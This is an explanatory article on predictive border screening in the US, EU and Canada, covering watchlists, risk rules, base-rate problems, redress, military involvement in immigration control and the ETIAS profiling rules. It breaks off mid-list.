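# Automated border security, risk prediction and the military's role in immigration control

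## How border control came to rely on prediction, and why soldiers are usually kept out of it

Border control is the checking of people and goods that enter or leave a country. For most of the twentieth century, an officer at a port, airport or road crossing looked at a passport, asked a few questions and decided on the spot. Authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union now do much of this work earlier and with software. Computer systems use airline bookings, visa applications, old travel records and camera images to pick out which travellers an officer should question, which applications a caseworker should read closely, or where in the desert a patrol should drive. *Algorithmic Truth-Making* (Eskiduman, 2026) describes a move from reactive checks at the border to managing risk before departure, with airlines checking digital permissions on the state's behalf.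 In several countries, soldiers and defence companies now take part in this work and defence budgets help fund it, though democracies used to leave most of it to civilian officials.

The change centres on the risk assessment, which uses rules or a statistical model to estimate how likely a person or application is to involve a breach of the law or a threat. Border agencies use different tools to make these estimates, and the tools fail in different ways.

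### Four kinds of tool

A watchlist is a list of named people whom officers should stop or check. *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction* (Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, 2023) reports that the main US terrorist watchlist held about 1.2 million people in June 2017, including about 4,600 Americans. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies nominate the names, and an FBI-run centre accepts almost all of them. The officer sees a hit when a traveller's details match an entry, but the match may be to the wrong person, or the entry itself may be wrong. A 2007 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found errors or inconsistencies in nearly 40% of the records it examined. Officers also can't use a watchlist to identify someone whom nobody yet suspects.

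Screening rules are meant to fill that gap. A screening rule is a pattern of characteristics or behaviour used to select travellers for closer checks, and each characteristic in it, such as an age band or a travel route, is called a risk indicator. In a plausible example from Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, CBP (Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency) receives intelligence that people who have spent time in a certain region pose a higher risk of terrorism. Its staff write a rule that searches travel records, visa applications and notes of past interrogations for signs of a stay there. An analyst looks up further records on each traveller who matches, and can tell officers at the airport to question that person. A person wrote the rule and can, in principle, explain it, but it flags aid workers and people who visited their grandparents in the region as well as terrorist recruits.

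To train a model on past outcomes, analysts take old cases whose results they know, such as visitors who did or did not overstay, and a computer, rather than a person, finds the combination of data fields that best separates the two groups. The model then scores each new case. This can reveal patterns that no official would have thought of, but it can also reproduce the habits of the officials who made the old records. Suppose two air routes carry 10,000 passengers each, and 1% of the passengers on both are smugglers. Officers have searched 1,000 people on route A and 200 on route B, so the files show ten smugglers on A and two on B. A model that counts known smugglers per passenger will rate route A five times as risky as B, though both have the same share of smugglers. Counting smugglers per search would correct the error if the officers had chosen whom to search more or less at random,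 but officers do not choose that way.

A sensor detects that something is crossing a particular place at that moment, but makes no forecast about a named traveller. Saucedo recounts in *Vision:Noise* that during the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped ground sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the communist forces' supply route, and a command centre in Thailand monitored the signals. Saucedo dates the technology's arrival on the Mexican border, at Chula Vista in California, to the early 1970s, while a 2021 Coda Story investigation dates the installation of 177 of the Pentagon's old sensors to after the war ended in 1975. By 2021 CBP had about 20,000 ground sensors on that border. Some sensors made the characteristic error of confusing animal footsteps with human ones, one of the faults that led to the cancellation in 2011 of a sensor-and-tower programme that had cost roughly $1.5 billion.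 Newer towers carry software that tells people from animals, and this again involves prediction because the software must estimate what a moving shape is.

### Why most flags are false

Most of the people a terrorism screening tool flags will be harmless, even if the tool is very good. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 travellers are real threats, and a test catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless travellers, who are known as false positives. Officers will therefore receive 10,089 names, of which about 0.9% are threats.

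The cause is the base rate, the share of real cases among everyone screened, which here is one in 10,000. When real cases are that rare, even a small error rate among the harmless majority produces many more false alarms than there are real cases. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez make the same point about terrorism without giving figures. Rarity also makes the tool hard to test, because an agency that has encountered five real attackers in a decade cannot reliably tell whether the tool catches 90% of attackers or 40%.

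Even so, the authority gains a lot. It now examines about 10,000 people instead of a million and finds 90 of the 100 threats, though it misses the other ten. If it had picked 10,089 travellers at random, it could have expected to find one. Whether this is fair depends mostly on what happens to the people who are flagged. Five extra minutes of questions for 9,999 harmless people is an inconvenience that airports impose every day. Refusing to let those people board, or detaining them, is harder to justify, because when the flag is the only evidence, the odds are more than a hundred to one that the person is innocent.

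The same test's flags are more often right when the thing it searches for is common. If 20,000 of a million visa applicants would overstay, it catches 18,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,800 others, so about 65% of its flags are right. A success rate from visa work is therefore weak evidence of how well the same software would work in counter-terrorism.

### Human review and proxies

Authorities usually answer worries about false positives by pointing to human review, in which an official examines a system's output before acting on it. If officials gave the 10,089 flagged travellers a second check that was as accurate as the first and independent of it, 81 threats and about 100 harmless people would remain flagged. The share of threats among those flagged would rise from 0.9% to about 45%.

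It is hard to make the review of a flag independent of the system that raised it. An analyst who opens other records or an officer who talks to the traveller brings in new information, but an official who sees only the flag and the data that triggered it is largely repeating the first test. Reviewers also need time, and the freedom to disagree with the machine without having to justify it to a superior. Review can become superficial, as the US watchlist shows. Nominations pass through several layers, but according to Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, the centre that runs the list seems mainly to confirm that agencies followed procedure, not to judge whether the underlying information is right. They add that an oversized list accustoms agents to false alarms and makes them less likely to recognise a genuine threat.

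Human review is especially poor at catching proxies, which are permitted data fields that stand in for forbidden ones, as place of residence can for ethnic origin. If nine in ten residents of a district belong to one minority, a rule about the district is nearly a rule about the minority, and deleting the "ethnicity" column changes little. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model will give weight to the district whenever past decisions were harsher on the people who live there. An official who reviews one file at a time cannot see the pattern, because it appears only across thousands of files. To find it, someone must compare how often the tool flags each group and how often it does so wrongly, which requires recording the characteristic that the tool may not use.

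The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, analysed leaked 2019 copies of two US lists, one of people barred from flying and one of people marked for extra searches. It concluded that nearly all the records on both had Muslim names. The rules for nominating people to the lists forbid relying on religion or national origin alone but allow them to be considered alongside other factors. The count of names does not show whether the imbalance came from prejudice in the nominations or from the agencies' choice of which violent groups to track, but it is a strong reason to ask the agencies for an explanation.

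### New agencies after September 2001

Prediction needs data from many offices in one place, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the US government a reason to merge those offices. On 1 March 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) absorbed the Immigration and Naturalization Service and 21 other agencies. It was the largest government reorganisation since the creation of the Department of Defense in 1947, according to Migration Information Source's *Revamped Homeland Security Department to Incorporate INS Duties*. DHS divided the old service's work among three bureaus. CBP, with 30,000 employees, took over the border, including the Border Patrol and customs. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), with 14,000, took over enforcement inside the country. A third bureau handled visas, residence permits and citizenship. The department that dealt with visa overstays was now also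 responsible for preventing terrorist attacks, the purpose for which it was founded.

In those same months the immigration service was openly applying a blunt screening rule. Men aged 16 and over from 25 countries, most of them Arab or Muslim, had to register with the authorities if they were in the country on temporary visas. Officials detained hundreds of men who had come forward voluntarily, and hundreds of Pakistanis left for Canada to avoid the process. Members of Congress doubted that the programme helped national security and demanded evidence that it worked. The rule selected people by sex, age and nationality, so it had an obvious base-rate problem, since very few of the men it covered were likely to be threats.

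The European Union took a different route to a common border agency. Its members had been abolishing checks at the borders between them since the Schengen Agreement of 1985, so each country came to depend on its neighbours' control of the outer frontier. The EU's governments adopted the founding regulation of Frontex, now the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, on 26 October 2004. According to the European Parliament's *European Agency for the Management of Operational Cooperation at the External Borders* (2004), its stated aim was better integrated management of the external borders. Frontex began operating a year later, at first coordinating national border guards, who kept responsibility for their own frontiers. The EU added a surveillance network for sharing information in 2013, and in 2019 a new mandate created a standing corps of uniformed officers with executive powers, due to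 reach 10,000 by 2027. Frontex describes the result as a shift from border management to "a key player in European law enforcement".

### Why armies stay out of policing

DHS and Frontex are both civilian bodies, but the preference for civilian enforcement is much older than either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* traces the English and American tradition to Magna Carta's promise that no free man would be punished except by the law of the land. Charles I billeted soldiers in private homes along the south coast of England, and when riots followed, commissioners tried the rioters under martial law. Parliament's Petition of Right of 1628 outlawed both practices. In the next century, Britain stationed troops in Boston to police a resentful population, which led to the Boston Massacre, in which soldiers shot into a crowd. The Declaration of Independence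 lists as a grievance that the King had set the military above the civil power.

Soldiers are usually kept out of policing for two reasons. The first is that armies train to defeat an enemy, whereas police officers deal with people who have rights, must use as little force as they can, and have to justify each arrest to a court. The second is that a ruler who can send soldiers against the population for ordinary purposes has less need to obey judges or voters. But a state that could never call on its army might be helpless in a real rebellion, and most democracies keep exceptions. Some also have permanent forces with military status that do everyday police work, such as France's Gendarmerie and Spain's Guardia Civil.

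In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. (A posse comitatus is a group that a sheriff summons to help keep order.) The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* notes that Congress passed the Act after white supremacists had regained power in the South, so that federal troops would not obstruct racial segregation there.

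The Act does not define "execute the laws", and the courts have developed three tests. Soldiers break the Act if they regulate, forbid or compel civilians' conduct; if they take a direct and active part in law enforcement; or if their involvement pervades the work of civilian officials. Mirasola (2026), in *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act*, writes that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, has traditionally applied all three. The Act clearly bars soldiers from carrying out arrests, searches or warrants.

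The Posse Comitatus Act still allows soldiers to help enforce the law in many cases. The Brennan Center counts 26 statutes that expressly authorise soldiers to enforce the law in some circumstances. The most important is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops to put down a rebellion or enforce federal law. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover the Coast Guard, or National Guard troops (the part-time forces of the states) while they answer to a governor. It also does not cover action with a primarily military purpose, such as guarding a base. Congress has also allowed the military to support the police indirectly with information, equipment and personnel, and such support has become routine at the Mexican border. Almost no one is prosecuted for violating the Act, and according to the Congressional Research Service, compliance depends in practice on the military's own restraint.

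In 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops under federal command and 700 Marines to the city. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025) describes training slides that listed twelve police functions soldiers could not perform. Instructors then told the troops orally that four of the twelve, including traffic control and crowd control, were allowed. An army official coached federal agencies to write "protection" instead of "security" in their requests for help, and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". The judge found that using soldiers to set up perimeters, block traffic and control crowds had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (Somin, 2026) explains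 that in October 2026, months after the troops had left, an appeal court held that the call-up of the Guard had itself probably been illegal, though under a different statute.

### Securitisation and the reply to it

Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for the process that brings security agencies into a field like migration. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when a person with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the state or a national identity, and an audience accepts that this justifies exceptional measures. If the audience does not accept this, the speaker has only attempted securitisation. They generally prefer to see issues return to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue over costs and courts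 can apply the usual rules.

In 2002, Didier Bigo thought that this account gave too much weight to dramatic speeches. He argued that police forces, intelligence services, border guards and their suppliers turn migration into a security problem through routine work such as building databases, writing risk profiles and competing for budgets. Their expertise then defines what counts as a danger. Jef Huysmans had argued in 2000 that European integration had a similar effect, because the removal of internal borders led officials to treat migrants, asylum seekers and criminals as one problem of internal security. Screening software fits Bigo's account better than the original because it works without a declared emergency and stays in use after the minister who bought it has left.

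Some border threats are real. US law requires CBP to detect and stop terrorists, drug smugglers and human traffickers, and people in all three categories do cross borders. They are hard to stop without shared intelligence. The official commission on the September 2001 attacks found that the CIA had known for well over a year that one of the hijackers held a US visa, but his name reached the watchlist only in August 2001, when he was already in the country. This failure happened because security and border agencies shared too little information.

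This objection partly misses the theory, since Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde study how a threat comes to be treated as exceptional and do not claim that securitised threats are imaginary. It does count against preferring ordinary politics in every case. The remaining disagreement is about whether the response fits the threat. A real smuggling network can justify shared files on its members without justifying a risk score for every visitor, and an emergency power that suits one month's events may still be in force ten years later.

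### How border and defence bodies merge

The merging of border and defence work rarely happens in one decision. It proceeds along several routes, which governments can combine.

Mirasola observes that the Defense Department now claims responsibility for protecting the southern border from unlawful entry, although statute gives that task to CBP. Once officials describe a civilian function as a military mission, they may be able to invoke the exception for military purposes. Since early 2025, the department has also taken over six strips of border land as military installations, where soldiers can arrest people for trespass.

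The military can supply staff for immigration control without sending troops on patrol. A legal opinion from the Department of Justice (2025) allows military lawyers to serve as immigration judges if they do so full-time and under civilian control. A confidential DHS memo, reported in NOTUS's *DHS Memo Sought to Deputize National Guard for Immigration Arrests*, went further and offered a legal rationale for using National Guard soldiers as immigration officers. No Guard soldiers had made immigration arrests by then, though some had done background work and protected the agents who made them. Under the 2025 opinion, the Justice Department must reimburse the military for the judges, but the defence budget can pay for military lawyers to work as prosecutors if the posting serves partly as training.

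Data sharing is even less visible. Intelligence agencies put names on the watchlists that border officers consult, and the EU is linking its border, police and migration databases so that officials can search across them. Armies and border agencies also buy from the same companies. In 2014 the Israeli defence contractor Elbit Systems won a $145 million contract for towers in Arizona, and in 2020 the American defence start-up Anduril won a contract for hundreds more. Eskiduman argues that such long contracts make the systems difficult to abandon and leave it unclear whether the state or the company is accountable when one harms somebody.

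## The US Automated Targeting System: screening travellers before they arrive

The Automated Targeting System (ATS) is software that helps CBP decide, usually before a plane takes off, which passengers its officers should look at more closely. Customs officials first used it to pick out suspicious shipping containers. The government still described it that way in March 2006, according to *Automated Targeting System*, a chronicle by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington. That November, DHS disclosed in a notice that the system also assessed people entering or leaving the country. CBP had processed 431 million passengers and pedestrians in the 2005 financial year.

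The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) lists three functions of the system (ATS). ATS compares travellers with watchlists and arrest warrants, compares their data with screening rules, and lets officers search many databases at once and see the results on one screen. Officers use this search to investigate hits from the first two functions.

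### One passenger's path through the system

A French engineer who wants to attend a trade fair in New York needs no visa, but she must apply online through the Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA) for permission to travel. CBP runs her application through ATS. If CBP approves it, she can board a flight, but an officer in New York will still decide whether to admit her.

She then buys a ticket, and the airline sends CBP her booking record, which can include her itinerary, contact details, payment method and travelling companions. Under a 2012 agreement between the United States and the EU, the first transfer is 96 hours before departure. Her passport details follow. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, does its own watchlist check, and its passenger data also go into ATS.

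A hit can now arise in two ways. Her name and date of birth may resemble those of someone on a watchlist. The officer then has to find out whether she is that person, which a passport number may settle. Or her trip may match a screening rule. The real rules are secret, but a hypothetical one could flag one-way tickets bought in cash shortly before departure on a route that smugglers use. If she bought such a ticket, the match is correct, and the officer has to judge whether she had an innocent reason.

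An officer at CBP's National Targeting Center in Virginia, or in an analysis unit at the arrival airport, reviews the hit. The officer can check records of the engineer's earlier trips and any visa refusals or arrests, and search public websites, so the review is partly independent of the rule that flagged her. However, nobody has yet asked her why she paid in cash.

If the officer finds nothing of concern, the traveller flies as normal. Otherwise the officer can mark her for a second inspection on landing, where colleagues may question her and search her bags before deciding whether to admit her. In a more serious case, CBP can cancel her travel authorisation or recommend that the airline refuse to board her. CBP also posts officers at some foreign airports, where they can consult ATS on mobile devices. These officers have no police powers in Paris, so the refusal is formally the airline's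 decision. But the airline has little reason to ignore the advice, because it may have to pay a fine and the cost of the return journey if it flies in an inadmissible passenger.

### The data behind a match

ATS is the official home of some records, including airline bookings. It keeps copies of others, and it looks up the rest in other agencies' systems when an officer needs them. The main sources for travellers are these:

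| Origin | Records |
|---|---|
| Airlines and other carriers | Bookings, passenger and crew lists, TSA passenger data |
| Earlier border crossings | Arrivals and departures, second inspections, seizures, licence plates with vehicle registrations |
| Applications | ESTA forms, visa files including refusals, student records, trusted-traveller memberships |
| Police and intelligence | The terrorist watchlist, arrests, warrants, Interpol data, CBP analysts' own reports |
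| Companies and public sources | Data brokers, an insurance industry database of stolen vehicles, public information from the internet |

Some of the copied files are sensitive, including data on victims of trafficking, domestic violence and other crimes who have protected immigration status, and old records from the registration programme for men from mostly Arab or Muslim countries. Officers may therefore still be able to find an entry for a man who obeyed the order to register two decades ago, although the programme never showed that he was a threat.

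The department makes copies partly to avoid constantly searching the original databases. This is sensible, but when an official corrects an error in the original, someone also has to make sure the correction reaches the copy.

The range of data has grown. Between January 2017 and July 2022, the Department of Homeland Security expanded its assessment with sections on vetting by facial recognition, information taken from travellers' electronic devices, financial reports collected under the Bank Secrecy Act, and commercial licence-plate readers. It also added a section on continuous vetting, in which the government keeps checking immigrants after their first screening.

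### Who writes the rules, and who can see them

CBP develops the screening rules from officers' experience, past law enforcement cases, trends in suspicious activity and raw intelligence, meaning reports that analysts have not fully evaluated. Some rules apply across the system, while users define others for a local operation or a particular piece of intelligence. A rule based on past cases can reflect the habits of the officers who handled those cases, a problem that also affects the British Home Office's sorting tools.

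Several agencies use ATS, including ICE, DHS's intelligence office and the Coast Guard, which is both a military service and a law enforcement agency. Intelligence and military staff can therefore see a tourist's booking without anyone deciding to involve the armed forces in her case.

DHS originally planned to keep its assessments of travellers for 40 years. In 2007, after EPIC and others objected, it shortened the period and dropped one broad permission to share data. Lund and Berthélémy, writing in July 2026 for European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of campaign groups, report that DHS now keeps official records in ATS for up to 15 years. DHS keeps biometric and biographical records in its wider systems for up to 75 years.

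A traveller can ask for the booking data that an airline supplied, but the screening rules and their results are harder to obtain. The Privacy Act, the US law on government files about individuals, gives a right of access only to citizens and permanent residents, and DHS has exempted ATS from most of it. Congress extended some of these rights to EU citizens in 2015, but only for data transferred to investigate or prevent crimes, which excludes border screening. The French engineer could still file a freedom of information request, but the same exemptions can limit what she receives.

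Part of this secrecy has a good reason, since a smuggler who knew that a rule flagged cash payments would use a card. But CBP could publish how many travellers the rules flagged in a year, and how many of the resulting inspections found a violation, without revealing how to avoid being flagged.

### Does ATS give travellers a score?

EPIC has long described ATS as a system that secretly assigns "risk assessments" to tens of millions of people. In July 2014 it sued CBP under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, a tool DHS analysts use to search for links and unusual patterns. EPIC said the tool took in risk scores from ATS and that travellers could not find out what went into the scores or correct a mistake. EPIC obtained some documents through the lawsuit, *EPIC v. CBP*, and in April 2017 was appealing for more.

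The department denies that it scores passengers. According to the 2017 assessment, ATS adds up points for cargo and vehicles, and in some places it automatically holds a shipment whose score passes a threshold. For travellers, it checks whether they match a watchlist or rule, but they "are not assigned scores". An official told reporters the same in December 2006.

EPIC's chronicle uses "score", "rating" and "risk assessment" almost interchangeably, and it quotes no document that shows a number attached to a passenger. The department's account of whether passengers receive numerical scores is more specific and probably right, although a car can receive a score even when its driver does not. ATS also ranks people in at least one setting. When visitors appear to have overstayed, it ranks them by priority, according to patterns of risk, before ICE receives their names as leads.

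The lack of a score also matters less to passengers than the long dispute might suggest, because a match with a single rule can lead to the same questioning as a high score and is no easier to challenge when the rule is secret. EPIC's more serious allegation is that CBP uses race and ethnicity in its assessments. Justice Department guidance of December 2014 barred federal officers from relying on such traits in routine decisions but allowed their use in national security and immigration work. Nobody can establish how far CBP uses that permission without reading the rules and counting the people they flag.

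### How often the flags are right

The best public evidence on rules run through ATS concerns a related use of the system. Two TSA programmes, Silent Partner and Quiet Skies, used ATS rules to choose airline passengers for extra screening. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that TSA had no comprehensive way to measure whether the rules worked. The auditors thought TSA could use the results of the extra screening, which it already held, to measure this.

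DHS ended Quiet Skies in June 2025, saying that the programme had cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single terrorist attack. Such attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence that the programme failed, but it also gives the public no reason to think it worked. Neither the audit's main finding nor the department's announcement included the share of flagged passengers who turned out to be dangerous.

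A useful test would compare the passengers whom the rules select with a random sample. If officers found violations in 5% of the selected passengers and 0.5% of the random sample, the rules would be ten times better than random selection at finding violations, though officers would still find none in 95% of the passengers selected. Each purpose would need its own test, since a rule that finds undeclared cash may be useless against terrorism.

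### Redress for a mistaken identity, and for a rule

DHS created the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP) in 2007 for people who have trouble at airports and borders. Anyone can apply, including foreigners. The applicant describes what happened and sends copies of identity documents. Officials check whether a watchlist or another record caused the trouble, then issue a redress number. The traveller can enter this number when booking so that the software can tell them apart from people with similar names.

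This works best for someone who shares a name with a suspect. It works less well for someone who really is on a list, because the government normally neither confirms nor denies it in its reply. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon held that the programme gave Americans on the No Fly List no adequate way to contest their place on it. The government now tells US citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding whether they are on that list, sometimes with a summary of the reasons, but foreign visitors have no right to be told.

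The engineer whose ticket matched a rule can use the same form. If the match came from a false record, such as a report that her passport was stolen, an official can correct it and the matches may stop. But if she did buy a one-way ticket in cash, her record is accurate and she has not been mistaken for anyone else, so a redress number will not help. Someone would have to decide that the rule was too broad or make an exception for her. She cannot argue for either because she does not know that the rule exists, and she will not learn from the reply whether anything has changed.

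Suing is hardly easier. Lund and Berthélémy point out that US courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, which is difficult for someone who does not know that the government processed her data. In practice, DHS TRIP offers a remedy for mistaken identity and factual errors, but very little for a traveller who is repeatedly sent to a second inspection because of a bad rule applied to an accurate record.

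### Learned models and social media

ATS no longer relies only on screening rules written by officers to make predictions. The facial recognition that DHS added to it uses machine learning. ATS also uses algorithms to decide whether records in different databases belong to the same person, and a mistake can give a traveller someone else's history before any rule has run. EPIC lists predictive modelling among the uses of the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, which draws on ATS data. These tools now raise the question of how the federal rules on "high-impact" AI apply to them.

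Social media gives the software much more data to analyse. Visa applicants must list their accounts. This is optional for visitors who travel on an ESTA, but on 10 December 2025 CBP announced that it planned to make it compulsory, citing a January 2025 presidential order on protecting the country from foreign terrorists. Lund and Berthélémy report that the change had not taken effect by 30 June 2026.

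A 2016 CBP assessment describes how officers use applicants' social media accounts to examine their friends, followers and "likes", and then contacts two and three steps away who may pose a risk or point to a dangerous affiliation. If everyone has 300 contacts, up to 90,000 people are two steps away and 27 million are three steps away. Overlaps between circles of friends make the real totals much smaller, but almost any applicant will be distantly connected to somebody the authorities distrust. A direct exchange with a known recruiter can be valuable evidence, but officers can learn very little about an applicant from a connection three steps away.

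### The draft agreement to search European databases

CBP knows much less about foreigners' lives at home than about their travels. An officer who looks up the French engineer may find every flight she has taken to the United States but no record of a conviction in Lyon. Since 2022 the US government has therefore required countries that want to keep visa-free travel to agree to an Enhanced Border Security Partnership, which would let each side query the other's databases automatically. The requirement affects 24 of the EU's 27 members; Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania are outside the visa waiver programme.

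The European Commission is negotiating a framework agreement on behalf of the EU, and each member state would then sign its own agreement naming the databases that US authorities could search. On 1 May 2026 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published a leaked draft. The covering document, dated 16 April, describes the draft as an agreement in principle between the lead negotiators. Member states received a revised text on 22 June, so some provisions may have changed. Any final agreement needs the European Parliament's consent.

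Under the leaked draft, US authorities could send a query when they had "reason to believe" that a traveller would pose a genuine risk to public security or public order. False information in an application would count as a reason, and so would risk patterns based on experience and trends in suspicious activity. This wording closely resembles DHS's description of its targeting rules, so matching a rule in ATS could apparently be enough to justify a query. The query would contain identity details, fingerprints or both. If the engineer's details matched a French record, France would have to confirm the match in "near real-time" and send her photograph and basic personal details if it had them.

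French authorities would also assess whether the record pointed to a risk, taking account of convictions, terrorist threats and immigration violations. If France's own agreement with the United States allowed it, they would pass on that assessment, again in near real time if she was already at the border. The draft would require a check by a French official only when the Americans then asked for further information. The official would have to check that request before anything more was sent.

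DHS has said it is interested in civil registers, records of serious crime and information on immigration status, which could expose a false identity or a dangerous past not recorded in any US database. In return, European governments would keep visa-free travel for their citizens and could search US databases for information about Americans coming to Europe. A common framework would also bind the US federal government to some data protection rules, which might be weaker in separate deals with 24 countries.

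EDRi considers the draft incompatible with EU law. Its most persuasive objection is that an official who must answer within moments cannot check whether an entry in a police file is accurate or what it meant in its original context. Police files contain hearsay and unproven allegations, and an American officer may detain someone at the airport because of an unchecked entry. The draft also allows fully automated decisions with serious consequences if national law permits them, whereas the member states had wanted a ban. ETIAS, the EU's own planned screening system for visa-free visitors, requires human review.

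Lund and Berthélémy also object that the draft's ban on discrimination covers religion, ethnic origin and several other traits but not political opinion. They fear that the US government could treat protest as a danger to public order, and they cite reports that a French scientist was turned away in March 2025 because of his views on President Trump. DHS denied this and said that he had been carrying confidential material from an American laboratory. Whichever account is correct, the draft omits political opinion, and adding it to the list would close the gap.

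Some of EDRi's claims go further than its evidence. It says that member states would have to share indications of risk, but also that they could do so only where their separate agreements allowed it. A government could leave that clause out, though it might then face American pressure over its citizens' visa-free travel. EDRi also says that ATS would keep the data for up to 75 years, but its own footnote gives a limit of 15 years for official ATS records. The draft also caps the number of queries, which rules out a search on every traveller. EDRi replies that the cap reflects technical capacity, and that US officials could still screen everybody's social media first to choose whom to search.

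### Canada's compliance score

The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) has built the kind of traveller score that DHS says it does not use. According to CIC News' *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (2025), its Traveller Compliance Indicator gives officers at land crossings a "compliance score" for each traveller. The officer then decides whether to let the traveller through or order a second inspection.

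The Canada Border Services Agency's *Departmental Plan (2023 to 2024)* called this predictive analytics and said the agency wanted to send fewer compliant travellers for inspection "based on their history of compliance". *Crossing the Line?* (Bellissimo, 2025) lists inputs that include up to five years of agency records, how often a person travels, the type of identity document, the vehicle and patterns of entry. The agency's description does not specify which outcomes the model learned from. The most natural choice would be the results of past inspections, and if the agency used those, the model may repeat officers' past choices of whom to inspect.

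The Canada Border Services Agency has tested the Indicator at six land crossings since 2023 and plans to use it at all land crossings by late 2027, a spokesperson said in CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’* (2025). He gave no date for airports and seaports. The Indicator cost about C$15.3 million to develop, and the agency expects to spend C$700,000 a year on upkeep. The agency's *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan* describes a new computer system that uses data analytics to help officers at road and ferry crossings make decisions. That fits the timetable, though the agency's description of the system does not name the Indicator.

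The spokesperson said the tool lets officers clear compliant travellers faster and concentrate on "unknown and higher-risk travellers". This benefits a lorry driver who has crossed 200 times without incident, but a first-time visitor may receive more attention solely because they have no crossing history.

Canada does publish the kind of comparison with random selection that would help in judging ATS. In the three most recent years reported in the 2026 plan, inspections of goods carried by travellers whom officers had selected produced a result 15.8, 17.3 and 13.7 times as often as random inspections. The agency has set a new target for at least 18% of examinations of travellers picked out by its targeting work to produce a result, which means it would accept up to 82% finding nothing. These figures cover the agency's selection as a whole, not the Indicator. The ratios show that officers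 and existing tools already choose far better than chance, and the Indicator will have to improve on that record to be worth its cost.

Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who studies responsible AI, told CTV News in an interview published by CP24 that officers would tend to defer to the score even though the decision is formally theirs. The agency says it will monitor results for different groups. But Bagheri doubts that the tool's builders can find biases they have already tried to avoid, and he wants independent scrutiny.

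Canada has a precedent for that. The agency uses written scenarios, much like ATS rules, to screen air passengers, and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), a watchdog with access to secret material, has examined them. NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* found that some scenarios had weak supporting documents, and that some indicators were legally protected characteristics or did little to narrow the group of people flagged. The reviewers could do this because each scenario consists of stated criteria that the agency has to justify. A learned score has no such list of criteria, so a reviewer of the Indicator would need its results for thousands of travellers, including some whom officers inspected at random.

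## ETIAS: the European Union's profiling of visa-free travellers

Americans, Britons and others who can visit most of Europe without a visa will eventually have to apply online for permission to travel, as the French engineer did before her flight to New York. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will check them before they set out for the Schengen area, which has no routine checks at its internal borders. The EU passed the law establishing ETIAS, Regulation 2018/1240, in 2018, but the system had still not started in December 2026. Anyone can already read which personal details its screening rules may use, which is more than CBP discloses about the rules in ATS.

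### From the form to the decision

In *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Karaiskou and Vavoula describe the data ETIAS will collect from visa-free travellers. The form asks for each applicant's name, nationality, passport, address, level of education and occupation. It also asks whether they have criminal convictions, have travelled to a war zone or have ever been ordered to leave a country. The system stores their IP address, which can show roughly where they applied from, but takes no fingerprints.

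Software then searches for her in EU databases, Europol and Interpol files and a new ETIAS watchlist, all of which concern people already known to some authority. It also compares her answers with the screening rules, which are meant to pick out risky travellers whom no authority knows. If there is no hit, the system issues the authorisation without an official reading the form.

A hit goes first to the ETIAS Central Unit, part of Frontex, where staff check whether it is correct. Like DHS TRIP, this check helps against mistaken identity but does little for someone flagged by a screening rule, because staff can confirm only that the technician did give Detroit as her home. The file then moves to the national unit of one member state. That unit must refuse authorisation if the hit comes from certain alerts in the Schengen Information System, the EU's main database of wanted and banned people.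 Otherwise an official has to judge the risk she poses, and can ask her for documents or, exceptionally, call her to an interview.

The databases themselves contain errors. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a survey by the EU's rights agency that found misspelt names and wrongly recorded nationalities in two of them. Statewatch's *‘Travel intelligence’* adds that Turkish officials have reported people's passports to Interpol as lost or stolen to stop them travelling. The ETIAS watchlist may rest on even weaker evidence. It covers people suspected of terrorism or other serious crime, and people whom the authorities have reasonable grounds to believe will commit such crimes. If the evidence is good enough for an alert in the Schengen Information System, the authorities must enter the name there instead, so Statewatch concludes that the watchlist is for the weaker cases.

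### How a statistic becomes a screening rule

Article 33 of the ETIAS regulation defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". As in EU data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The algorithm compares each application with a set of risk indicators. Article 33 does not specify how complex the algorithm must be, so a short list of if-then conditions would satisfy the definition.

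The European Commission starts the process by defining the risks. One legal act describes in general terms what counts as a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk, and a second names specific risks, which the Commission must review at least every six months. Its evidence is supposed to come from several places:

- the Entry/Exit System, a database that records when foreign visitors cross the outer border and flags those who have not left in time
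- ETIAS's own figures on refused applications
- correlations between answers on the form and later overstays or refusals at the border
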